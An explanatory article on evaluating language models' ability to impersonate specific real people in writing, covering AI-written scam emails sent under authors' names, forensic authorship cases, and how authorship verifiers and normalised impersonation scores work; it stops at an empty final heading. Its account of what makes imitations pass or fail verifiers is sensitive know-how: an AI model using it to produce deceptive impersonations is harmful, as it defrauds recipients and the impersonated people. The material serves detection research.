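# Measuring how well language models can impersonate specific real people in writing

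## What it means to impersonate a person in writing

Impersonation in writing means producing text meant to pass as the work of a particular real person. Forgers have long done this by hand. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) can attempt it on request, using the person's name, a few samples of their writing and whatever is online about them. Researchers measure how well these attempts work with authorship verification, a method from forensic linguistics for deciding whether the same person wrote two or more texts.

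In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack (2026) describes one such attempt. On October 6, 2026, he received an email praising his book on statistics, under the name of David Epstein, who has written several best-selling nonfiction books. It came from a Gmail address and opened with "Hi, Poldrack", which he found a bit odd, but the rest made sense, so he answered in earnest. By the third email, the next afternoon, the prose sounded so machine-made that he wrote to Epstein's office. The office confirmed that Epstein had not sent the emails and said that numerous other authors had reported similar ones.

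The sender used Epstein's name, wrote like an author enjoying another author's work, and showed some knowledge of the book, such as its parallel code in two programming languages. Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which gave a decent list of giveaways. The sender greeted Poldrack by surname, which an experienced journalist does not do with a stranger. The praise resembled the back cover and mentioned no chapter or sentence that had stuck with the reader. Every reply began with flattery, then restated Poldrack's points one by one with a parallel from the writing life, and ended with a single open question. The emails also contained nothing that could only have come from Epstein, and never referred to his own books, his newsletter or a story he had reported.

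The most important problem is that the emails contain nothing peculiar to Epstein. Their repetitive structure suggests that a machine wrote them, but a careful human swindler could have avoided both the repetition and the surname and still not have sounded like him.

### Style and knowledge

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) defines impersonation as mimicking the linguistic characteristics of a target author, the real person being imitated, so that others wrongly attribute the text to that person. That definition suits a study of language habits, but it is a little narrow for emails like Poldrack's, because people also recognise each other by what they say. Impersonation here therefore covers both style and knowledge. Style is how the target author writes, including spelling, punctuation, word choice, sentence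 structure and the way a letter opens. Knowledge is what the target author knows, believes and remembers.

Scam emails to authors tend to include many details about the recipient. Victoria Strauss (2026), in *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built*, reproduces one that its sender forgot to finish. It claims to come from an editor at HarperCollins but still has bracketed slots for the recipient's themes, characters and genre. Anyone can collect these details from a bookseller's page, so they are no evidence of who is writing.

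In *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"*, Postrel reprints in full a letter to her signed "J.K. Rowling". It discusses Minoan wool exports, a subject in Postrel's history of textiles, and introduces its supposed author as the writer of the Harry Potter series. Postrel also prints an email that the novelist Neal Stephenson supposedly sent to a children's author. Stephenson publicly called the messages sent under his name "AI slop that I wouldn't be caught dead writing". The emails used a real author's name and referred correctly to the recipient's book, but their style was nothing like the supposed sender's. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns in its *Scam Alert*, updated in August 2026, that such approaches keep growing in number and quality, so they may not all stay this crude.

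A test of the target author's own knowledge looks different. One of Claude's suggestions to Poldrack was to mention the chapter on Dutch chess twins in Epstein's book *Range*. The book has no such chapter. Epstein would say so, while an obliging model might well agree and elaborate. (Poldrack chose to ask the sender what it wanted instead.)

Imitating a person's writing style means copying their idiolect, the set of language habits characteristic of one person. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard made the strong claim that every native speaker has "their own distinct and individual version of the language", and that it shows in the choices they make in their texts. His example was the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags", which does not look distinctive, though someone else would have written "take" or "bring" instead of "carry". A Google search in 2004 found 7,740 pages with the first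 six words of the sentence, but only seven with those words followed by "carry".

Tim Grant, in *Txt 4n6*, a chapter on the authorship of text messages, assumes less than Coulthard does. Even if everybody has an idiolect, it may not be visible in every text, especially a ten-word message. An analyst can observe consistency, meaning that a person does the same thing from one text to the next, and distinctiveness, meaning that other people do something else. One of Grant's cases had two possible writers and about 200 messages known to come from each. Writer A always spelt "don't" as "dont", and writer B always as "dnt", so the spelling of that word separates them cleanly. But A always wrote "just", while B wrote "just" a third of the time and "jst" otherwise. A "just" in a disputed message is therefore about three times as likely from A as from B, which is some evidence that A wrote it but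 far from decisive.

Grant also asks whom a writer is distinct from. Showing that someone's habits are rare in the whole population is much harder than telling two suspects apart. An imitation of Epstein could move a long way from the imitator's own style towards Epstein's and still be just as close to many other writers of popular nonfiction.

In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant warns against treating idiolect as a fixed essence that identifies a person whatever they write. People present themselves in writing partly on purpose and partly from habit, and they write differently to a bank than to a sister. An analyst therefore needs texts that the target author certainly wrote (known texts), preferably of the same kind as the text whose authorship is at issue (the questioned text).

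### Three murder cases

British police and courts dealt with impersonation in writing well before language models existed. Danielle Jones disappeared on June 18, 2001, and within hours two text messages were sent from her phone. Police suspected that her uncle, Stuart Campbell, had written them. One message, reproduced in Crime+Investigation's *The Danielle Jones Case*, is entirely in capitals and calls him "the best uncle ever". Danielle normally texted in lower case, according to the website Simply Forensic, which is not the strongest source. Coulthard analysed the messages and found it unlikely that she had written them, and his evidence contributed to Campbell's conviction for murder in December 2002. According to Grant, it was the first case of its type to reach the UK courts.

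The messages sent from Jenny Nicholl's phone after she disappeared, on June 30, 2005, were better informed. They mention her father, a car that jumps out of gear, and a friend called Jak, who also turns up in her genuine texts. A reader who checked only the content would have found plenty to believe. The spelling points elsewhere. Coulthard compared the disputed messages with known texts by Nicholl and by her lover, David Hodgson, and picked out nine small features on which the two differed. Four of the contrasts are easy to see in the messages that later became public:

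| Feature | Nicholl's known texts | Disputed texts | Hodgson's known texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "have to" | have2get | ave2 go | ave2 hope |
| "my" | my finga | me dad | me pnckets |
| "phone" | fone | phone | phone |
| "I am" | im | i am | i am (police interview only) |

Grant later made a rough numerical comparison by recording which of Coulthard's features each message contained and scoring the overlap between pairs of messages from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical features). Nicholl's eleven public messages averaged 0.23 with one another, and Hodgson's seven averaged 0.11. These averages are low even for texts by one person because a short message has room for only a few of the features. Every pair of one Nicholl message and one Hodgson message scored 0, partly because Coulthard had chosen features that distinguished the two writers. The disputed messages were significantly less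 similar to Nicholl's than hers were to one another, but they were not significantly less similar to Hodgson's than his were to one another.

Coulthard told the court that the disputed texts were inconsistent with Nicholl's style and compatible with Hodgson's. When lawyers pressed him, he said that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors, so this evidence did not prove that Hodgson wrote them. The jury convicted Hodgson in February 2008 on this and other evidence. The same caution applies to machine imitations, because it is usually much easier to show that the target author did not write a text than to show who did.

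There is little sign that Campbell or Hodgson studied how his victim wrote, but Jamie Starbuck did. The NZ Herald reported that he killed his wife Debbie in April 2010 and spent the next 31 months travelling the world while sending her family updates from her email account. Debbie used semicolons all the time and Jamie seldom did. Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, recount that semicolons were more frequent in the disputed emails than anywhere in Debbie's own writing. That count alone would not have settled who wrote the emails, because people's rates vary. The grammar settled it, because the semicolons were in positions where Jamie used them and Debbie did not.

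Suppose one writer puts semicolons between complete sentences and another puts them between the items of a long list. To imitate the first, the second writer can double or triple the number of semicolons in an email while still putting every one in a list. Jamie Starbuck similarly noticed a habit but missed the rule behind it. It would take experiments to find out whether a language model, which has no semicolon habit like Jamie's to suppress, would make the same mistake.

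The analysts had to guard against finding what the police expected. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) explain that they split the work, and that Grieve, who did the analysis, received only a restricted flow of texts.

### What does not count as impersonation

Campbell, Hodgson and Starbuck were human, and their messages read that way, but their impersonations still failed. A model could likewise sound perfectly human without sounding at all like Debbie Starbuck. An AI-text detector, a program that judges whether a machine wrote a text, doesn't measure how closely the text resembles a particular person's writing.

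Writing in a genre is also easier than writing as a specific person. MacLeod and Grant (2017), in *Linguistic levels of identity assumption in undercover online operations*, studied police trainees who had to take over a real person's side of an online chat. The trainees had about thirty pages of her earlier chats and two hours to prepare. Five of the seven still wrote "lol", which never occurs in her messages. They were imitating how they thought people like her wrote. After the linguists taught them, "lol" nearly vanished, but "yeh", another form she never used, remained their second most common way of writing "yes". It seems hard to notice which forms a person never uses, even with samples of their writing available.

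Disguising one's own style, which Zeng and Nini call obfuscation, doesn't require imitating anyone in particular. An anonymous letter-writer succeeds if nobody can trace the letter, whoever's style it resembles. Hodgson may also have tried to disguise his style. Detectives asked him to type a message during an interview, and both versions he produced have "my" and "myself", although Coulthard had found that he habitually wrote "me" and "meself". Grant notes that the request gave him an opportunity to disguise his writing. An impersonator usually has to hide their own style as well as imitate the target's, because any of their own habits that remain in the text make the imitation less convincing.

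Open parody and ghostwriting can require the same skill with style as deceptive impersonation. A columnist who writes a mock Stephenson chapter labels it as a joke, and a speechwriter works for the politician who will deliver the words and answer for them. Neither gives anyone a harmful false belief. Their text may be identical to an impersonator's, so no measurement of the text can distinguish them. A score for stylistic likeness measures how well a model can imitate a person's style, but whether the imitation is deceptive depends on how someone uses it.

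### Three judges

Whether an imitation succeeds depends on who judges it. The judge may be a verifier, a program that compares the questioned text with the target author's known texts and scores how likely it is that one person wrote them all. It may also be a stranger, who has read perhaps one book by the target author or nothing, or someone who knows the target author.

In an invented example, a woman named Anna texts in lower case, without full stops, and writes "tmrw" for "tomorrow". Her brother receives a text from an unknown number that says "running late tmrw, tell mum to start without me". A verifier with enough of Anna's texts for comparison might well accept it because it matches her habits, although a single line is very little evidence. A stranger would see nothing wrong with it, but her brother rejects it at once because he knows that their mother died in the spring. The real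 Anna then borrows a colleague's phone and dictates a message asking whether he has fed the tortoise they have kept since childhood. The message comes out with capitals and full stops, so the verifier may well reject it, but her brother immediately accepts that it is from her.

The judges make mistakes for different reasons. A verifier built on style doesn't take the mother's death into account, and the brother may never have noticed how Anna spells "tomorrow". The stranger can only judge whether the message is plausible. Poldrack was in that position on the first evening, when he had a name and a compliment but no letters from Epstein to compare.

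People who know the person being impersonated may also fail to spot the impostor. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reconstructs how someone using the name of the British journalist Caroline Williams sold a story to the news section of *Science*, which published it in June 2026 and took it down in September. The impostor also pitched *Nature* a story on a subject Williams might have covered. Two experienced editors there, one of whom knew her personally, needed several rounds of emails before they realised something was wrong. A scientist who had known Williams for years received a request for quotes and was confused by its tone.

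Cutts ran the pitch to *Nature* through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated it 100% machine-generated, though she found no conclusive evidence that the scammer used AI. The rating would have given an editor a reason to check the pitch more closely, but it could not have shown that someone other than Williams sent it, since journalists can use chatbots to write their emails too.

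## How authorship verification works

A verifier computes a score s(K, Q) for how similar the questioned text Q is to the known texts K. It outputs "same author" if the score is above a threshold t and "different author" otherwise. (Some verifiers compute a distance instead, so a low number means the same author.) Verification methods differ mainly in how they compute s. The choice of t is separate and determines which kind of mistake the verifier makes more often.

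Authorship attribution starts from a list of candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the only candidates for the emails that Poldrack received were David Epstein and two cookery writers. An attribution program would probably name Epstein because the other two fit even worse, while a verifier could reject all three. An analyst can always break attribution into a series of verifications, one for each candidate (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024, *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*). An AI-text detector doesn't use the known texts.

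### Counting shared sequences

The simplest verifiers count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words. Counting spaces, the phrase "I asked her" contains three character 9-grams: "I asked h", " asked he" and "asked her". Nine characters usually cover two or three words, which is enough to catch a habitual phrase.

The version of n-gram tracing that Zeng and Nini used lists the distinct 9-grams in the questioned text and in the known texts, then counts how many are on both lists. The score, called the Simpson coefficient, is that count divided by the length of the shorter list. If the questioned text has 400 distinct 9-grams, the known texts have 3,000, and 60 are on both lists, the score is 60/400, or 0.15. Dividing by the shorter list keeps the score from falling merely because the analyst has a lot of known text.

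People who write about the same topic use the same words, so two strangers who both write about mortgages share the 9-gram "mortgages". Shorter sequences don't solve this problem. Nini and colleagues give the example of the 4-gram "f th", which occurs in "if the" and "of the" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". A verifier that counts this 4-gram may match two strangers because both write about grief therapy. It may also reject a genuine text because the target author has changed topic.

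Content masking reduces this problem by hiding the words that indicate the topic. POSNoise, which Halvani and Graner introduced in 2021, replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with symbols for their parts of speech. It keeps punctuation and function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "would", which hold a sentence together. The sentence "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes "I got a ADJECTIVE NOUN that was ADJECTIVE to NOUN NOUN".

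Masking also removes some real evidence of authorship. In the Jenny Nicholl case, it would hide the difference between "fone" and "phone", since both are nouns, but not the difference between "my" and "me". Halvani and Graner found that masking clearly helped when the texts came from different domains and often hurt when they came from the same domain. This is what one would expect if unmasked verifiers got part of their accuracy from the topic.

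### Comparing the author with impostors

Even after masking, a score of 0.15 means little by itself, because any two emails may overlap that much. Koppel and Winter's 2014 impostors method compares the known texts with texts by other people, called impostors.

Suppose an analyst has a questioned email, some known emails by the target author and 100 emails by other people (the impostors). The program picks a random subset of features, typically common character 4-grams, and uses only those to compare the questioned email with the known emails and with each impostor email. It records whether the known emails were the most similar, then repeats the comparison with a new random subset. If the known emails are the most similar in 90 rounds out of 100, the score is 0.9. Changing the subset lowers the score of a text that resembles the target author's writing in only one or two features, because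 the known emails will be the most similar in rounds that include those features but not in many of the others.

Zeng and Nini used a variant that records where the known texts rank among the impostors, so second place still earns some credit. It draws 300 features in each of 25 rounds and is more likely to select impostors who write like the target author, which makes it harder for the known texts to rank first.

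The impostors should write in the same genre as the target author, because almost any two chat logs look similar when compared with an academic article, even if different people wrote them. Nini and colleagues report an earlier test by Halvani in which the method correctly decided 92% of chat-log cases when the impostors were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors, and to 54% with business emails or academic articles, compared with 50% for guessing.

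### LambdaG

LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues propose, also compares the target author with other people, but it does so with probabilities:

1. The program masks all the texts with POSNoise and splits them into sentences.
2. From the known texts it builds a grammar model, which gives the probability of each token (a word, punctuation mark or part-of-speech symbol) after the tokens before it, up to nine of them. If the author never used a particular sequence, the model falls back on shorter ones, so that no token gets a probability of zero.
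3. It builds 100 reference models in the same way. Each uses a random sample of sentences by other people, as many sentences as there are in the known texts.
4. For each token in the questioned text, it divides the probability under the author's model by the probability under each reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the 100 models.
5. It adds up these averages for the whole text.

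Suppose a questioned text has three function words and is scored against a single reference model. The author's model gives the words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the reference model gives each of them 0.1. The ratios are 2, 1 and 3, and their product is 6. Adding the natural logarithms of the ratios gives 0.69 + 0 + 1.10 = 1.79, the logarithm of 6. The middle word adds nothing because the author is no more likely to use it there than anyone else.

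The 6 is a likelihood ratio. It means that this text is six times more probable if the target author wrote it than if someone else did, provided that the models are right. It doesn't mean that the odds are six to one that the author wrote it. Those also depend on the other evidence, through Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing the text = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the candidate author and one other person were equally likely to have written the text, a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. With nine other equally likely people, the same ratio raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. Forensic analysts therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court.

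LambdaG's score is a sum over words, so an analyst can colour each word by how much it contributed. The phrases that contribute most are often unremarkable, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb. Nini and colleagues attribute this to habit: one academic gets used to writing "it is known that" and another "it is well established that", without either noticing. They take LambdaG's accuracy as support for this theory, though the method could be accurate for other reasons.

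LambdaG seems to depend less on the choice of comparison texts than the impostors method does. When Nini and colleagues used academic papers as the comparison texts for chat logs, about the worst choice available, accuracy fell from 0.955 to about 0.69, which is still better than guessing.

### Style embeddings

LUAR and STAR are neural networks that learn stylistic features from examples, whereas in all the methods above a person decides what to count. Each network turns a text into a style embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so that texts by the same author should lie close together. The version of LUAR that Nini and colleagues tested cuts a document into 16 equal segments, takes a random run of 32 consecutive tokens from each, and combines these samples into a list of 512 numbers. It was trained on comments from a Reddit collection covering a million users.

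The training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns from pairs of texts with the same author and pairs with different authors. When Nini and colleagues trained LUAR further on their own data, they used a standard penalty for each pair, where d is the distance between the two embeddings:

- for a same-author pair, the penalty is d;
- for a different-author pair, it is 2 − d, or zero if d is more than 2.

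Two texts by the same person at a distance of 0.5 add 0.5 to the training loss. Two texts by different people at the same distance add 1.5, and they add nothing once they are at least 2 apart. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which pulls each author's texts together and pushes different authors' texts apart. The finished network can then place texts by people who were not in the training data.

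Evaluators usually compare embeddings by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. In two dimensions, the points (3, 4) and (4, 3) lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. The cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, so their cosine distance is 0.04. The points (3, 4) and (4, −3) lie in directions at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1.

To interpret the distance between two texts, we need to know how far apart genuine texts usually are. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured this using Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. With LUAR, the average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265. With STAR, the averages were 0.138 and 0.293, and the best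 threshold was 0.196. A pair of texts at a distance of 0.23 would therefore count as the same author under LUAR but as different authors under STAR.

These networks learn their own features, which can easily include topic. Nini and colleagues used posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to build one test that exposes this. Each same-author pair has one post about statistics and one about academic life, while both posts in each different-author pair are about statistics, so judging by topic gives the wrong answer every time. Without masking, LUAR was right in 61% of these cases, compared with 89% on Wikipedia discussion pages. LambdaG was right in 87% of the Stack Exchange cases and 88% of the Wikipedia ones.

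Masking the text for LUAR raised its accuracy on Stack Exchange to 68% but cut it from 81% to 58% on Reuters news articles. Reporters tend to cover the same subjects for years, so LUAR may have been identifying them by subject. But LUAR was also trained mostly on ordinary text, so it may handle masked text poorly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A language model's own probabilities

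One could also ask a large language model directly whether two texts have the same author. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that a language model gives to every possible next token.

One method for testing whether texts A and B have the same author first uses a language model to rewrite both in a neutral style. It then gives a model the neutral and original versions of A, as an example of how to turn one into the other, followed by the neutral version of B. Finally, it measures the probability the model assigns to the original version of B. If A and B have the same author, the example should help the model predict B's original wording, so the probability should be higher.

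Some texts are easier to predict than others, no matter who wrote the example. To correct for this, the researchers subtract a baseline, which they get by replacing A, the example text, with ten texts from the same dataset. These ten texts play much the same role as impostors. The researchers then swap A and B, repeat the procedure and average the two results.

The scores are F1, which combines the share of a verifier's "same author" answers that are right with the share of same-author pairs it finds. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method averaged 75% over eleven test sets, against 70% for both STAR and LUAR. The better of two methods that asked the model directly whether two texts had the same author averaged 57%. Much of what a language model has learned about style evidently doesn't affect its answer to a direct question.

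The probability method's advantage over embeddings was largest where topic gave no help. One family of tests asks whether neighbouring paragraphs share an author. On the 2023 version, which did not control for topic, the embedding model STAR scored 79% and the probability method 78%. On the hardest topic-controlled version, STAR scored 60% and the probability method 68%. However, the ten comparison texts came from the same source as the test texts, and an analyst working on a real case may not have texts that match so well.

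### Errors and calibration

A verifier can attribute someone else's text to the author (a false acceptance) or reject a text the author did write (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Two verification methods can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. On travel reviews, Nini and colleagues found that the impostors method and a method based on file compression were both right about 69% of the time. The compression method wrongly accepted other people's reviews and wrongly rejected genuine ones at about the same rate, 31% to 32%. The impostors method accepted only 9% of other people's reviews, but it rejected 52% of the genuine ones. A verifier's rate of false acceptances therefore can't be judged without also knowing how many genuine texts it rejected.

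Two common measures avoid the choice of a threshold:

- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent.
- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier gives 1.

In Gupta and Ishihara's reviews, LUAR had an AUC of 0.961 and STAR 0.936. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) compared 50 methods on texts in ten languages. Embeddings from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, did best, with an equal error rate of 7.6% and an AUC of 0.968. The best simple n-gram method had 21.3% and 0.874. These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the different-author pairs were drawn from the whole collection and many must have been in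 two different languages, which makes them easier to tell apart.

A verifier with an equal error rate of 7.6% would still accept around 1,650 texts by other people for a typical author, because the test collection had 21,808 candidate texts. Huang and colleagues also had the methods search the collection for texts by the same author, and the best method put a correct text among its top five only 26% of the time.

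Neither measure shows a court or a company how strong the evidence is in a single case. That requires calibrated scores. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. If it rains on only 60% of them, the forecasts may still rank the days correctly, but the probabilities are too high.

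The scores of n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LUAR and STAR aren't likelihood ratios, and LambdaG's raw ratios are usually too extreme. Analysts generally calibrate all these scores with logistic regression. They collect pairs of texts whose authorship they know, preferably of the same kind as the texts in the case, and fit a straight line, y = α + βx, that turns the raw score x into a calibrated log-likelihood ratio y. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a raw LambdaG score of 4 would become 1, which would lower the likelihood ratio from about 55 to about 2.7.

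Evaluators usually check the result with the log-likelihood-ratio cost. A same-author pair with likelihood ratio LR receives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR), and a different-author pair receives log₂(1 + LR). The evaluator averages the penalties within each group and then takes the mean of the two averages. The ratio of 6 from the toy case receives a penalty of 0.22 if the target author wrote the text and a much larger 2.81 if not, because the evidence was then misleading. A verifier that always returned a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, would score exactly 1.

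On emails, LambdaG's raw scores received a penalty of 3.63, much worse than scores that provide no information would receive, and calibration reduced this to 0.43. On scientific papers, calibration reduced the penalty from 18.04 to 0.89, so even the calibrated scores provided little information.

Raw scores exaggerate the strength of the evidence partly because some texts are long and repetitive. If the three words of the toy case occur twice, the ratio goes from 6 to 36, although repeating a pet phrase adds little new evidence. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections that need no labelled pairs. Over fifteen collections of texts, the better one, which accounts for repetition, beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests. It is therefore nearly as good, and the analyst doesn't have to find hundreds of comparable texts for a rare genre such as threatening letters.

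### The PAN contests

For a long time researchers tested verifiers on whatever texts they had, which made the results hard to compare. PAN, a series of contests in digital text forensics that began in 2007, gave them common data and rules. Versions of the impostors method won the verification contests of 2013 and 2014, and a neural network that predicts text character by character won in 2015. Researchers later found biases in the 2014 and 2015 data, including clues from topic, and the organisers accounted for these from 2020.

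The 2020 and 2021 contests used fan fiction, and in 2021 the test authors and topics were new to the verifiers. In 2022 the organisers made the task harder by mixing essays, emails, text messages and business memos, and in 2023 they mixed writing with speech. Nini and colleagues quote the 2022 organisers as saying that a naive method, which compared character n-grams by cosine similarity, beat every entry. The contest data had only 112 authors, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, sophisticated verifiers that do well on one kind of text can't be trusted to do well across several.

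### Accuracy on ordinary human writing

Nini and colleagues tested verifiers on twelve kinds of English text. Half the cases in each set were same-author cases, so guessing would score 0.5. LUAR was run on the unmasked text.

| Kind of text | Average questioned text (tokens) | LambdaG accuracy | LUAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 754 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Amazon product reviews | 868 | 0.921 | 0.876 |
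| Forum posts | 817 | 0.909 | 0.879 |
| Work emails (Enron) | 882 | 0.906 | 0.719 |
| Blogs | 882 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 626 | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 2,114 | 0.873 | 0.614 |
| Film reviews | 366 | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| Scientific papers | 2,492 | 0.782 | 0.704 |
| Yelp reviews | 167 | 0.765 | 0.746 |
| Travel reviews | 252 | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| Reuters news | 942 | 0.705 | 0.812 |

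Small differences in the table mean little because the email test had only 96 cases, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Genre matters at least as much as length. The scientific papers were more than three times as long as the chat logs, yet LambdaG did far worse on them. Academic prose has strict conventions that leave writers less freedom than chat does. The two papers by each author were also nearly 16 years apart on average, and style changes over time. In news articles, editing may remove the reporter's own habits.

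Length seems to affect accuracy among the reviews, which are more alike. LambdaG was right in 92% of cases with about 870 tokens and in 76% to 80% with fewer than 400. A single email or text message is often even shorter. On the Yelp reviews, LambdaG accepted 25% of other people's texts and rejected 22% of the genuine ones.

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) separated genre from length more carefully, using German texts from a fan-fiction website. The main verifier was Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether two texts share an author. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts, although the stories were about seven times as long as the reviews. Reviews were still the easiest when the researchers made every text 500 words long and all the training sets equally large, with best scores of 0.84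 for reviews and 0.74 for both stories and forum posts.

Comparing texts across genres is usually harder, but evaluators often have to do it because they may have someone's articles but not their private messages. Kiefer and colleagues also tested English news articles and tweets by the same journalists. A multilingual style embedding scored 0.88 when both texts were articles and 0.69 when one was an article and the other a tweet. Gemma scored 0.87 on these mixed pairs after training on pairs of the same kind. On the German texts, a version of Gemma trained on a mixture of genres did better on cross-genre pairs than versions trained only on the genre combination being tested. Narrow training data therefore seems to cause much of the loss across genres, although pairs that included a story remained difficult even for the best version.

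## How a verifier's score becomes a measure of impersonation

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of a model's imitations of one person as that person's own work. This impersonation success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the verifier accepts other texts. If it also accepts 20% of texts by other people, imitating the person has not raised the acceptance rate. If it accepts only 25% of the person's genuine texts, the imitations pass almost as often as the person's own writing.

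### Baselines

The evaluator therefore runs the same verifier on human texts as well. Pairs of texts by one person give the same-author baseline, and pairs by two people give the different-author baseline. If the verifier accepts 85% of the genuine pairs, 5% of the different-author pairs and 20% of the imitations, then

normalised score = (20 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 15/80, or about 19%

The imitations cover 19% of the distance from a stranger to the target author. At 0% they would score no better than other people's texts, and at 100% they would score as well as the author's own. The score falls below zero if the verifier rejects imitations more often than it rejects strangers' texts. It can also exceed 100%, which usually means something is wrong with the measurement.

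The same formula works for average similarities and distances. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to its targets among the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested, with an average LUAR distance of 0.300. Their baselines were 0.197 for the same author and 0.371 for different authors, so the score is 0.071/0.174, or about 41%. But those baselines describe the whole pool of reviewers, and the targets were the 100 whose style varied least. Among the reviews the researchers chose from these 100 people, those by the same person were only 0.131 apart on average. Using that as the same-author baseline lowers the score to about 30%. The lower figure seems fairer, because a very consistent writer is harder to match.

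*Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch, 2022) used an earlier kind of normalised score. Models rewrote one Reddit user's posts in the style of another, the target, and the paper measured separately how far the result moved away from the first user and towards the target. On one set of posts, plain paraphrasing scored 91% for "away" and 1% for "towards", so a text can evidently lose its author's style without gaining the target's. The best method scored at most 16% for "towards". This is probably better than it looks, because a score of 100% required an embedding identical to that of the target's sample posts, which even new posts by the target would not have.

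A verifier's score can measure impersonation only if the verifier can tell the human authors apart. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared texts by three literary authors with machine imitations and found that embeddings responded only moderately or weakly to the authors' styles. An evaluator should therefore test the verifier on human texts of the same kind before scoring any imitations.

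### Fifty bloggers

Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, applied both baselines to imitations of 50 bloggers. For each blogger, the open model Qwen 3, in a version with 32 billion parameters, wrote posts on five topics taken from the blogger's real posts. It wrote each post in four ways, which makes 1,000 texts:

- with no information about the blogger, as a control;
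- with five of the blogger's posts as samples;
- with a style profile that the model had compiled from the blogger's posts, but no samples;
- with samples by the blogger, samples by three other people to avoid, and figures such as average sentence length.

Sawant's two accounts of the experiment differ on whether the model that received five samples was explicitly told to match them. According to the workshop paper, it was not. The longer version, *PersonalBench* (2026), prints a prompt with that instruction.

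Sawant then scored the texts with three kinds of measure. LUAR compared five generated posts at a time with five real ones, because it separates these bloggers much better with five posts (an AUC of 0.96) than with one (0.76). A second language model, GLM-4, used each blogger's posts to write five yes-or-no questions about style traits, then checked how many of these traits a text had. Separately, it judged whether the same person could have written the text and a real post. The third measure compared how often the texts used 60 common function words.

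| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Traits matched | Judged same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |
| Model, no information | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Model, five samples | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Model, style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
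| Model, samples and contrasts | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |

On LUAR, all four methods scored lower than a random other blogger would. The best method, which used five samples, has a normalised score of (0.508 − 0.626)/(0.756 − 0.626), or about −91%. The methods hardly differed, given that each score has a margin of error of about 0.02. In a smaller test on ten of the bloggers, text written by GLM-4 also scored below the different-author baseline, at 0.417 to 0.576.

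The other measures give very different results for the same texts. On function words, the control has a normalised score of 98%, although the model had no information about the blogger. Normalised scores are less informative when the baselines are close together, and for this measure they are only 0.047 apart. A model that uses function words at ordinary rates will come close to almost everyone's usage.

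The three kinds of measure barely agreed on individual texts either. The correlation was 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between the trait score and function words. Sawant concludes that they measure different things. This is plausible, but noise may partly explain the low correlations. LUAR is much less reliable on single posts, and two noisy measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing.

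Without baselines, a reader could mistake a poor imitation for a good one. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) measures closeness to the target as (1 + cosine similarity)/2. On Sawant's blogs, a stranger's writing would score 0.81 on this scale and the blogger's own would score 0.88. An imitation that scored 0.75 would be further from the target than a stranger's writing, even though 0.75 may sound like a high score.

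### Language models as judges

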